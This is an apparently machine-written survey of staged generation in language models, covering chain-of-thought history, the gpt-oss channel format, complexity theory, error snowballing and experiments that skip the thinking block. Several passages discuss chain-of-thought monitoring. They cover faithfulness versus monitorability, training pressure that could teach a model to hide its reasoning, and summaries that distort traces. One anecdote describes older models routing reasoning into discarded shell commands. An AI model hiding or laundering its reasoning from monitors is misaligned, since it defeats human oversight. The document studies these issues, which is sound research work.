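# Separating exploratory reasoning from committed answers in language models: effects on accuracy, calibration and oversight

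## How a model's output is divided into reasoning and answer

Most leading large language models now produce text in two parts. The model first writes a reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, in which it tries approaches, checks them and may revise its conclusions. It then writes a committed answer, the text that the system delivers and that people judge it on. Developers adopted this division mainly to get more correct answers to hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. The division also interests people who supervise these models, because the trace is a written record of what looks like deliberation.

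The trace can contain two kinds of work, exploration and synthesis. In exploration, the model tries approaches without committing to any of them. In synthesis, it selects or combines material from the exploration before answering. Staged generation is any arrangement that produces exploration, synthesis and answer as distinct parts.

### One token at a time

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and the step repeats. Models that work like this are called autoregressive. Write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the reasoning trace and $y$ for the answer. The whole output is then a single sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$, and its probability factorises, as *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) sets out in logarithmic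 form:

$$P(z, y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) = P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

A reasoning trace can affect the answer because, when the model starts writing the answer, the trace is part of its input, just as the question is. The order of writing matters for the same reason, since a model that writes a number before doing the arithmetic cannot go back and change the number.

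The formula does not specify where $z$ ends and $y$ begins, so the division into reasoning and answer has to come from somewhere else. It also allows the answer to depend on the trace without guaranteeing that it does, since $P(y \mid x, z)$ might be much the same whatever $z$ contains.

### From prompting to reasoning models

The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) names the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues as a forerunner of chain-of-thought prompting. Nye and colleagues had models write down intermediate computations, mostly for problems about programs. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a general technique that requires no training. The prompt placed eight worked examples before the question, each with the reasoning written out between question and answer, and the model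 imitated the pattern. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples showed only answers, but wrote out the subtraction and addition and reached 9 when they included the reasoning. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model rose from 17.9 to 56.9 percent correct. Small models gained nothing because they wrote fluent but illogical chains, and the 8-billion-parameter PaLM fell from 4.9 to 4.1 percent.

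Prompting relies on the ability a model already has. The next step was to improve that ability through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For chat models, the scores had come from a second network trained to predict human preferences. Many reasoning tasks can be scored without such a network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run code against unit tests, or pass a step of a theorem to a proof checker. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this by its standard name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and considers it an improvement on the older method because it does not need human feedback.

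OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before responding. Models trained this way are now called reasoning models. On the 2024 AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* suggested thinking of o1 as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompts already in use.

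OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how to train such a model, but *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does, for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek took a base model, skipped the usual stage of imitating human demonstrations, and gave it a template asking for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for using the tags. DeepSeek did not score the content of the reasoning. During training, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the same AIME. Its traces grew longer and came to include checks, reversals and alternative approaches, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

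### The channel format

The simplest way to mark the boundary is with a pair of tags. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025 with downloadable weights, use a more elaborate format. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a format in which every message the model writes belongs to a named channel that indicates who should see it. The analysis channel holds the chain of thought, and the final channel holds the answer for the user. A third channel, commentary, mostly carries calls to outside tools, but according to OpenAI's guide to the format, it sometimes carries a short plan for the user.

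Here is an invented case. Someone asks: a shop cuts the price of an 80-euro coat by 25 percent, then raises the new price by 25 percent; what does the coat cost now? The model writes a marker that opens the analysis channel, and then:

> If the price falls 25 percent and then rises 25 percent, is it back to 80? A quarter of 80 is 20, which leaves 60. A quarter of 60 is 15, which gives 75. Or is the rise 25 percent of the original price? That would give 80 again, but the question says "the new price", so the rise applies to 60. I'll answer 75 and mention why it isn't 80.

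It closes that message, opens the final channel, and writes:

> The coat costs 75 euros. The increase is a quarter of the reduced price, so it does not undo the cut.

The first paragraph is exploration, including a wrong guess and a doubt about the wording, and the second is synthesis. Both are in the analysis channel. The format marks only the boundary between trace and answer, so a researcher who wants synthesis as a separate stage has to construct it.

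Ronacher (2026) points out in *What Is Reasoning* that the analysis and final channels contain the same kind of text, and that a marker only causes software to route the text elsewhere. Models learn in training to keep scratch work out of the final channel, but they can fail to do so. Ronacher reports that some older models, with their thinking mode switched off, put their reasoning into shell commands and sent the text to a device that discards it.

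### Four senses of separation

Separating reasoning from the answer can mean separating them by order, context, reward or audience. Evidence about one kind of separation does not necessarily apply to the others.

The simplest way to divide the output is by order, with the reasoning before the answer. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of this order by giving Google's LaMDA model examples with the same kind of reasoning placed after the answer. The model solved 6.1 percent of GSM8K, compared with 14.3 percent with the reasoning first and 6.5 percent with none. To test whether the model merely benefits from having more tokens to compute with before it answers, they also replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, and it solved 6.4 percent. This second control is limited because the number of dots matched the length of the equation needed, which is much shorter than a full chain of thought.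 In current products, the reasoning may not all come first. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models describes visible text appearing before and between stretches of reasoning, and Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for the Claude models, describes reasoning between tool calls.

Context is the text available to each stage. In the coat example, one call to the model produces both the reasoning and the answer, so the answer is conditioned on the entire trace, including the wrong guess of 80. In multi-pass generation, the stages run as separate calls, and the system's designer decides what passes between them. The answer is then sampled from $P(y \mid x, g(z))$, where $g(z)$ might be a single draft, a summary, or the best parts of five traces. OpenAI's entry in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics worked somewhat like this. The system generated many candidate programs per problem,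 and a separate selection procedure chose the 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, while random selection would have averaged 156.

After gpt-oss gives a final answer, the software should delete the analysis that led to it before the conversation continues. If the coat's buyer asks a follow-up question, the model's context includes its answer of 75 but not the doubts expressed in the analysis. OpenAI has since moved away from this design, and its GPT-5.6 models by default carry forward available reasoning from earlier turns.

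The reward used in training can depend on the final answer, the reasoning or both. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the accuracy score depended only on the final answer. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the helpfulness score depended only on the final answer, the harmlessness score also covered the reasoning, and a further score measured the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. OpenAI says that it put no direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning of gpt-oss, out of concern that such pressure could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

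But an ungraded trace is not an untouched one. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for each question and gave output $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If four of the sixteen outputs are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0 (ignoring the format reward), each correct output gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Because each output includes both the trace and the answer, the objective "reinforces any reasoning trace z that yields a correct answer" (*Native Reasoning Models*), whether or not the reasoning is sound. A change in the trace caused by grading only the answer is called feedback spillover.

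Audience means who gets to read each stage. OpenAI decided to show users a model-written summary of o1's chain of thought instead of the raw text. Its reasons included user experience and competitive advantage, and it also linked audience to reward. It argued that if the chain of thought is to be useful for monitoring, developers should not train it to comply with policy or please users, and that without such training it may contain things users should not see.

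Comparisons between systems tend to change several of these at once. Between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI changed the order, the reward and the audience, and also used far more computation on each answer. The rise from 12 to 74 percent therefore cannot be attributed to any one of these changes. Wei and colleagues' control is more informative about order because it kept the same model and changed only the position of the reasoning.

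### What an observer can see

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four tiers of access to a model's reasoning, rather than just shown and hidden. The tiers are ordered by how close they come to the model's computation, and each step away from it can lose or distort information.

| Visibility tier | What the observer has | What the step from the tier above can drop | What it can add |
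|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | The numbers inside the network as it runs | – | – |
| Raw trace | Every reasoning token, as the model wrote it | Computation that never reaches the text | Steps that played no part in producing the answer |
| Processed trace | A summary, or a filtered or compressed version | Hedging, backtracking, self-correction | Overstated coherence, unsupported claims |
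| User-facing text | The answer or explanation on the screen | Considerations that did not survive into the answer | Wording chosen for clarity, policy or persuasion |

In the coat example, a processed trace might read "Applied two successive 25 percent changes to reach 75 euros." This is accurate, but it omits the first guess and the doubt about which price the rise applies to, so a reader would think the model was more certain than its original trace suggests. Losing such details can matter in ordinary work too. *Reasoning*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, notes that an answer may settle on one interpretation of a question when the model considered several in its trace, and that a user who sees the trace can reword the question.

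Anthropic states that the summaries it returns come from a different model than the one that did the reasoning, so they can contain errors the original model never made. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends using a summariser as a filter, because a raw trace may contain harmful material or reveal a developer's private instructions.

How often these losses and additions happen has to be measured, and Li and colleagues tested only the two innermost tiers. Their claims about summaries and user-facing explanations are reasoned expectations. They also insist that calling a trace visible means only that it is disclosed. A visible trace may lack faithfulness, meaning that it does not reflect what produced the answer. It may also have poor monitorability, meaning that a monitor (a person or second model that reads the output to detect some behaviour) may miss that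 behaviour even with the relevant text in view.

### Accuracy, calibration and oversight

Whether separation is worth having depends on three questions, and the answers need not agree.

Whether staged generation improves accuracy depends on what it is compared with. A model that writes ten thousand tokens before answering uses far more computation than one that answers at once. With the same budget, the second model could generate many answers and select one by vote. An equal-compute comparison, which allows both methods the same number of tokens or calls, is therefore the fairer test of whether the stages themselves improve accuracy.

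Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated model is correct on 80 percent of the answers to which it assigns 80 percent confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. A model can become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. Suppose reasoning before answering raises a model's accuracy from 60 to 75 percent and its average stated confidence from 65 to 95 percent. Its overconfidence then grows from 5 to 20 percentage points.

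Oversight depends on how much a monitor can detect from the committed answer alone, and how much more it can detect by also reading the exploratory reasoning. Li and colleagues require a monitor to beat a baseline on cases that were not used to develop it. A natural baseline here is a monitor that reads only the committed answer, because the difference in performance between the two monitors measures what access to the reasoning contributes. That difference could be large for a model that writes down its plans and close to zero for one that reaches its answers without writing out the steps that matter.

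## Theoretical arguments for and against separate stages

In theory, exploring before answering could help for three reasons. A model may need to write intermediate text to work out the answer at all, an answer given too early may distort the text that follows, and a later stage can choose among several drafts. The main objections are that a later stage of the same model has no new information, that material gets lost between stages, and that a single pass could have used the same number of tokens.

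### Serial computation

A transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers, and each token passes through the stack once. Each layer can use the results of the layers below it, so a network with 60 layers can carry out a chain of roughly 60 dependent steps before it produces the next token. It can do many computations in parallel within each layer, but a longer question doesn't allow a longer chain. When the model writes a token and reads it back, it starts another pass through the stack.

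Suppose a model is given a list of 1,000 rearrangements of five cups in a row and must find their final order. It can do this in small steps by writing down the arrangement after every move. If it has to answer at once, it must combine all 1,000 moves within a fixed number of layers. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that no network of fixed depth can do this for lists of every length.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it writes between reading an input of length $n$ and answering.

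| Intermediate tokens | Yes/no problems that transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits with a fixed number of layers can handle however long the input |
| About $\log n$ | At most those that a computer can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$; no concrete problem is known where so few tokens help |
| About $n$ | At least every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
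| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The general result is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

Here $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, solves in about $t(n)$ steps. $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set that some transformer solves with $t(n)$ intermediate tokens, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count. The left-hand inclusion means that a transformer can simulate each step of the machine with one token. The right-hand inclusion limits how much the tokens can add, because an ordinary program can reproduce the transformer's work in a number of steps that is roughly the square of the number of tokens.

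*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for networks that round their numbers to a fixed precision, as real ones do. Without intermediate tokens, such networks can solve even fewer problems than TC⁰ contains. With $T$ tokens, they can compute anything that a circuit of about $T$ logic gates can. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that larger token budgets continue to make more problems solvable. For any reasonable budget $r(n) \geq n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some problems need more than $r(n)$ tokens but no more than about $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$.

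These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, and training may not find that setting. The claim that transformers need intermediate tokens also rests on unproved conjectures and applies only as problems grow, so a deep network might well track twenty cup moves without them. But when Li, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on synthetic problems, the results fit the theory. A single layer was enough for parity, which is easy to compute in parallel. For composing permutations (the cups), repeated squaring and evaluating logic circuits, networks without intermediate tokens needed great depth or failed outright, while networks with them succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

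The theorems do not require the intermediate tokens to be hidden or labelled as reasoning. In Merrill and Sabharwal's definition, the transformer keeps appending tokens, and the last one is its answer. A reply that shows its working before a final line fits this definition as well as a trace in a separate channel does. The argument therefore supports putting the reasoning before the answer, but gives no reason to use separate contexts, rewards or audiences for the two. For oversight, it implies that if a problem needs more dependent steps than the network has layers, some of the intermediate state has to pass through the text, although the theorems do not require that text to be legible to a person.

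### Premature commitment

When a model answers first, its answer becomes part of the input for everything it writes afterward. In *When to Think, When to Speak*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026) train models to alternate between private reasoning and partial answers, and they treat each visible token as a commitment that narrows what can follow. The generation process still allows a model to reverse itself, for example by writing "No. Actually, yes." How strongly an early answer constrains later text depends on how the model has learned to continue text, which must be determined by experiment.

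Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, ran an early experiment on GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 model then used in ChatGPT. They wrote 500 yes/no questions on each of three topics: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95 percent of the time. GPT-4 got 83 percent of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60 percent, and every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745 (which is 9,685). Zhang and colleagues then opened a new session and asked only about the false claim, such as whether 13 divides 9,677. GPT-4 rejected 87 percent of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67 percent. They called this hallucination snowballing,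 in which a model makes further mistakes in support of its first, including mistakes it can recognise when asked about them separately.

The study's design has weaknesses. The right answer was always yes for the prime-number questions and always no for the other two topics, so a model that habitually opened with the wrong word would do very badly even if it could work out the answers. Every claim the models were asked to check was false, so a bias towards "no" would raise the recognition rate. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut the error rate to 4 percent for GPT-4 and 9 percent for ChatGPT, but that improvement would also be expected if the serial-computation argument were right. Snowballing also persisted when the reasoning came first. GPT-4 still got 58 questions wrong, and 55 of those answers involved a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

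Researchers have since retested parts of this finding on later models, with different questions and mixed results. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) took 111 wrong answers from three models, one of them a reasoning model. They replaced the first false fact in each answer with the true one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 percent, but substituting a different false fact reduced further errors about as much. The models gave the right fact in isolation on only 2 of the 111 items, so their errors on these obscure questions mostly came from missing knowledge, and rarely from justifying a claim they could recognise as wrong.

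*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared Qwen3 models of different sizes and measured how much more likely a false claim is after another false claim than after a supported one. The ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the largest, while the chance of a false claim after a supported one fell from 74 to 29 percent. Multiplying these figures gives the chance of a false claim after another false claim, which fell from about 80 to about 50 percent. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, found newer models repeating the same wrong citations from turn to turn. None of these studies repeats Zhang and colleagues' full design on current frontier models.

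Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested more directly whether it matters whose error it is. Tsui planted the same error (say, that 1 + 1 is 3) either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and defined the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in model's reply})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

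Tsui measured a "blind spot" in language models, the percentage by which their recovery rate falls when an error is attributed to the model instead of the user. It averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without reasoning training, so a model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors attributed to the user recovers from only about 28 of the same errors attributed to itself. These errors were planted, which exaggerates the everyday problem. When Tsui presented errors the models had made naturally as someone else's, the models caught only 4 to 11 percent of them. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and adding "Wait" after the error removed 89 percent of the blind spot in the others. Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data that contain almost no examples of self-correction. If that's right, premature commitment is largely a trained habit, and it is weakest in the reasoning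 models that now do most staged generation.

Moving the answer ahead of the reasoning makes a model commit earlier and also compute less before it commits, so it is hard to tell which causes the harm. Diffusion language models help separate the two because they fill in a blank text in any order, so an answer placed first can still be settled last. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked for the answer before the reasoning. The accuracy of an ordinary left-to-right model fell by up to 67 percent in relative terms, while that of a diffusion model trained from scratch fell by at most 14 percent. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) compared delaying the answer slot in diffusion models with delaying part of the reasoning by the same amount, and delaying the answer gave higher accuracy on all three models. This is fairly direct evidence that the timing of the commitment itself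 matters, though only for an unusual kind of model with a marked answer slot.

A separate reasoning stage doesn't guarantee that a model commits late, either. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that agents settled on their eventual action with a median of 51 percent of the reasoning still to come. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) sampled fresh continuations from successive points in a trace and found that commitment built up gradually, then jumped by 11 to 44 percentage points when the model first tried out a concrete assignment.

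An early mistake inside the trace can also greatly reduce accuracy. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models a sound solution as their first step, but changed its result by 1 or 10. Accuracy fell from 95 percent with the unaltered solution to 29 percent with the altered one for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and from 71 to 37 percent for Qwen3-8B, although both models could backtrack before answering. Their low blind spot in Tsui's kind of test therefore does not guarantee that they will recover from a plausible wrong start on a hard problem.

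### Selection among drafts

If one draft can start badly, several drafts offer a way out. Say a model is right with probability 0.4 on each draft, and it writes five independent drafts. The chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^5 = 1 - 0.078 \approx 0.92$$

If a selector then picks a correct draft in 70 percent of the cases where one exists, the system is right with probability $0.92 \times 0.7 \approx 0.65$, compared with 0.4 for a single draft.

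The result of this calculation depends mostly on the selector. Picking one of the five drafts at random gives 40 percent accuracy, so it finds a correct draft in about 43 percent of the cases where there is one. A selector that does worse than this lowers accuracy below that of a single draft. Voting, the selection rule used in self-consistency, does not always help. If the question has only two possible answers, the majority of five drafts is right just 32 percent of the time. With many possible wrong answers, the errors scatter and voting does much better. The argument is strongest where checking is easier than solving, as with a factorisation or a program that comes with tests.

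The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the drafts are independent. Drafts from one model on the same question tend to share errors, such as a misread phrase or a faulty shortcut. As a simple model, suppose that on a fraction $c$ of questions the five drafts are either all right or all wrong, and that on the rest they are independent. Each draft is still right 40 percent of the time, and $c$ is the correlation between any two of them. Accuracy with the same selector is then $0.4c + 0.65(1 - c)$.

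| Correlation $c$ | At least one right draft | Accuracy after selection | Gain over one draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 65% | 25 points |
| 0.25 | 79% | 58% | 18 points |
| 0.5 | 66% | 52% | 12 points |
| 0.75 | 53% | 46% | 6 points |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | none |

The selector may also share the errors. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B accepted flawed reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 as sound in 45 percent of cases. When asked to re-examine the cases it had accepted, it changed its verdict in only 4 percent of them. The two models came from different companies, but a model judging its own drafts has no obvious advantage.

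A system can choose among drafts before they are complete. Liao and colleagues sampled 64 openings of 512 tokens each, scored them, and continued only the most promising. This matched the accuracy of voting over 64 full traces with up to 70 percent less computation. But the scorer was a separate network trained to rate mathematical steps, so the result doesn't show that a model can pick its own best openings. *Explore-Execute Chain* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to short plans.

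### The case against

The most general objection comes from information theory. Let $x$ be the question, $a$ the correct answer and $z$ the exploratory text. Everything in $z$ comes from the question, the model's weights $\theta$ and random sampling, and the random choices have no connection with $a$. So

$$I(a; z \mid x, \theta) = 0$$

where $I$ measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A later stage with the same weights and the same question learns nothing about the answer from reading $z$.

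The objection is correct, but it proves less than it seems to because its formula describes a reader with unlimited computing power. The number 9,677 already determines whether it is prime, so even a full proof adds nothing by this measure, but someone still has to do the divisions. The objection does apply when the model lacks a fact. A model that doesn't know where a minor painter was born won't find out by writing five drafts, and the 2-in-111 result of Sadi and colleagues suggests that many factual errors are like this. The objection doesn't apply to a stage that searches the web, runs code or calls a different model, because that stage brings in information from outside.

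A second objection is that important material can be lost when one stage passes only part of its work to the next. If each hand-off preserves what matters 95 percent of the time, and the losses are independent, three hand-offs preserve it $0.95^3 \approx 86$ percent of the time. In the selection example, this lowers the success rate from 65 percent to 55, which is still better than a single draft. But at a correlation of 0.75, the rate falls from 46 percent to just under 40, slightly worse than a single draft.

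*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured losses of this kind in a pipeline that writes financial reports. One model call extracts figures from company filings, a second computes ratios, a third writes the text and a fourth reviews it. After the first stage, each call sees only the previous call's output. The researchers planted 346 numerical errors after the first stage and asked GPT-4o to spot them at each point in the pipeline. A wrong cost figure is easier to question than a fluent sentence about rising costs, and GPT-4o caught 72 percent of the errors in the extracted figures but 51 percent in the final report. The detection rate fell by an average of about 11 percent per hand-off, with the largest drop at the first.

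Singh and Pawar also compared checks at every hand-off with a single check at the end. With no checks, 61 percent of the planted errors survived, compared with 58 percent with the final check and 16 percent with the hand-off checks. They attribute the difference to timing, but the final check could only flag errors, while the hand-off checks also passed corrections on to the next stage. The comparison therefore shows that correcting errors between stages helps, but not how much the timing of the check matters.

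Passing work between separate contexts loses information, a problem that a single pass avoids. But the loss is sometimes useful. If an early wrong guess would make later reasoning worse, a fresh call without that guess in its context has an advantage. A designer has to decide which effect is larger for a given task. The later stage may also fail to use what it receives. Yang and colleagues warn that a model learns to ignore its plans if its training examples pair each solution with a plan summarised from that solution afterwards.

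The last objection is about compute. Five drafts of 2,000 tokens each use 10,000 tokens before the selector runs. The fair comparison is with a single pass that has the same total budget, which is more than 10,000 tokens, and that pass may well be right more than 40 percent of the time. It can also contain a longer chain of dependent steps than any one of the short drafts. The hierarchy theorem of Le and colleagues doesn't resolve this comparison, because it ignores constant factors, including a fivefold difference in budget.

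Whether to use extra computation to lengthen a single pass or to start afresh probably depends on why the single pass fails. If it runs out of steps, more steps should help. If it starts with a mistake and doesn't recover, as Liao and colleagues' experiments with altered first steps suggest often happens, much of the extra computation goes into elaborating that mistake, and a fresh start is the better use of it.

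### Testable predictions

The arguments have consequences that experiments can check:

- If serial computation is the main benefit, intermediate tokens should help most on problems with long chains of dependent steps and least on recall of facts. A visible worked solution should do about as well as a hidden trace of the same length.
- If premature commitment does separate harm, a model that has already stated an answer should do worse than one that has done the same amount of computation without stating one. Moving a draft to a fresh context should help models with a large blind spot more than it helps reasoning models.
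- The gain from several drafts should shrink as their errors coincide, and vanish when the selector does no better than chance. Confidence based on agreement among drafts should be too high wherever they share mistakes.
- In equal-compute comparisons, several passes should beat one long pass only where bad starts cause most of the errors. Extra stages that see only summaries should lower accuracy, unless the omitted material was misleading.
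- Where a model cannot solve a problem without intermediate tokens, altering the trace should alter the answer. On problems it can solve within a single trip through its layers, the trace may make no difference, and a monitor that relies on it could be reading text that played no part in the result.

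## Experiments that remove, shorten or move the reasoning stage

If accuracy comes from writing out intermediate steps, it should matter little whether the steps are in a separate trace or in the answer. Researchers have tested this by skipping the reasoning stage within a single response, cutting it short, breaking it into pieces, putting it after the answer, or replacing some of its text with the network's internal numbers. Most of these experiments compare two modes of the same model, or two models with the same training data, so they isolate the stage's effect better than a comparison between GPT-4o and o1 can.

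### Skipping the thinking block

A reasoning model usually opens a thinking block, explores inside it, closes it and writes out a solution. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) filled the block themselves with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," then closed it and let the model continue. They call this NoThinking. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on output from R1.

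The paper compared the two modes at equal budgets by capping the number of tokens. When the model reached the cap, the software closed the thinking block if it was still open and made the model give a final answer immediately. On AMC 2023, a set of American high-school competition problems, NoThinking scored 51.3 percent and normal thinking scored 28.9 percent with a cap of 700 tokens. NoThinking generally stayed ahead up to about 3,000 tokens, but normal thinking did better on single attempts at around 3,500.

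This comparison gives both modes equal compute, but the cap interrupts normal thinking much more. A trace that would normally run to thousands of tokens has hardly started at 700, so the model has to guess from an unfinished exploration, while in the other mode it has already written much of a solution. The result is good evidence that a short budget is better used to write a solution than to begin a long search. It doesn't show that the search is worthless, because with no cap, normal thinking scored higher on single attempts on five of the seven benchmarks.

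The two exceptions were tests of formal theorem proving, where NoThinking matched normal thinking with less than a third of the tokens. These tests are difficult, and OpenAI's o1 solves only 30 percent of the problems in one of them. Ma and colleagues do not explain the result.

With NoThinking, too, the model still reasons. After the dummy block, it works through the problem step by step in its solution before stating the answer. The experiment removes only the separate stretch of false starts, checks and reversals. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, skipping the block barely reduced the number of tokens, presumably because the model did similar work in the visible solution. LiveCodeBench was also the only benchmark where normal thinking did better even at low token budgets.

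A Qwen model of the same size without reasoning training did much worse on theorem proving, coding and two years of the AIME than the reasoning model did with NoThinking. So reasoning training improves the written solution even when the model skips exploration.

Ma and colleagues also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. With the same budget per attempt, NoThinking scored higher than normal thinking only when $k$ was at least 2. This advantage is useful only to a system that can tell which attempt is right.

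### Easy and hard questions

*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared normal thinking with an empty thinking block under a looser budget of 16,000 tokens. It tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH500, which has five levels of difficulty. The two modes were about equally accurate on levels 1 to 3, though the empty block was slightly better on level 1. Thinking was more accurate on levels 4 and 5, the hardest.

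*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on both easy and hard questions. The easy half has 1,460 questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. The hard half has puzzles, algorithmic tasks and competition mathematics. Several of the models tested are hybrids, which let the user switch thinking on or off without changing the weights.

| Study | Model | Questions | Thinking off | Thinking on |
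|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K (grade school) | 85.1% | 87.9% |
| | | MATH500 (high-school competitions) | 80.6% | 90.2% |
| | | AIME 2024 | 24.2% | 53.5% |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Easy half | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| | | Hard half | 14.0% | 47.7% |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Easy half | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| | | Hard half | 32.1% | 58.3% |

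The gap on the hard half is large partly because of how Aggarwal and colleagues selected the tasks. They kept a type of task only if Qwen3-1.7B with thinking beat the much larger Qwen3-235B without it by more than 10 percentage points. They kept an easy general-knowledge question only if another model, which does not use a thinking block, gave the reference answer eight times out of eight, so there was little room for improvement. But Zhang and colleagues used standard test sets without such filters and also found that gains grew with difficulty, from about 3 points to 10 and then 29.

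Both papers somewhat understate how much thinking helps on easy questions. Aggarwal and colleagues write that models overthink simple queries without improving performance, yet each hybrid model in the table gained about two points from thinking on the easy half. Zhang and colleagues call NoThinking the better choice for simple problems, yet both of their models scored higher on GSM8K with thinking, the smaller one by 9 points. These gains may not justify the extra tokens. Sonnet 4 used an average of 706 thinking tokens per easy question, and Qwen3-8B used 1,588.

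Exploration can also lead a model to abandon a right answer. Aggarwal and colleagues sampled 128 responses per model and looked at questions where one mode was reliably worse. In several, the model found the right answer early but kept reasoning, introduced conflicting information or bad reasoning, and gave a wrong answer. Meaningless extra options in multiple-choice questions also lengthened the thinking by about 42 tokens each.

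One remedy is to let the model choose. During training, Zhang and colleagues forced half of the sampled responses to skip the block and half to use it, and scored a response $y$ to question $x$ by

$$A(x, y) = \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{no thinking}] + R(x, y) - \bar{R}_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Here $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{R}_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's average score on that question, and $\delta$ is a small bonus for skipping thinking. With $\delta = 0.05$, skipping increases the expected reward whenever it lowers accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The trained 7-billion-parameter model skipped thinking on 99.6 percent of GSM8K, 76.6 percent of MATH500 and 6.3 percent of AIME. Its responses were 40 percent shorter on average than the original model's, and its accuracy was 2.3 points higher.

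Those 2.3 points can't all be attributed to the choice of mode, because the model also had extra reinforcement learning on mathematics. A rival method that shortened responses without skipping the block gained 1.0 point from training on the same problems. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with no bonus, it still learned to skip thinking on 70 percent of GSM8K problems and half of MATH500 problems, but on almost no AIME problems. Rewarding correctness alone was therefore enough for it to learn roughly where the block helps.

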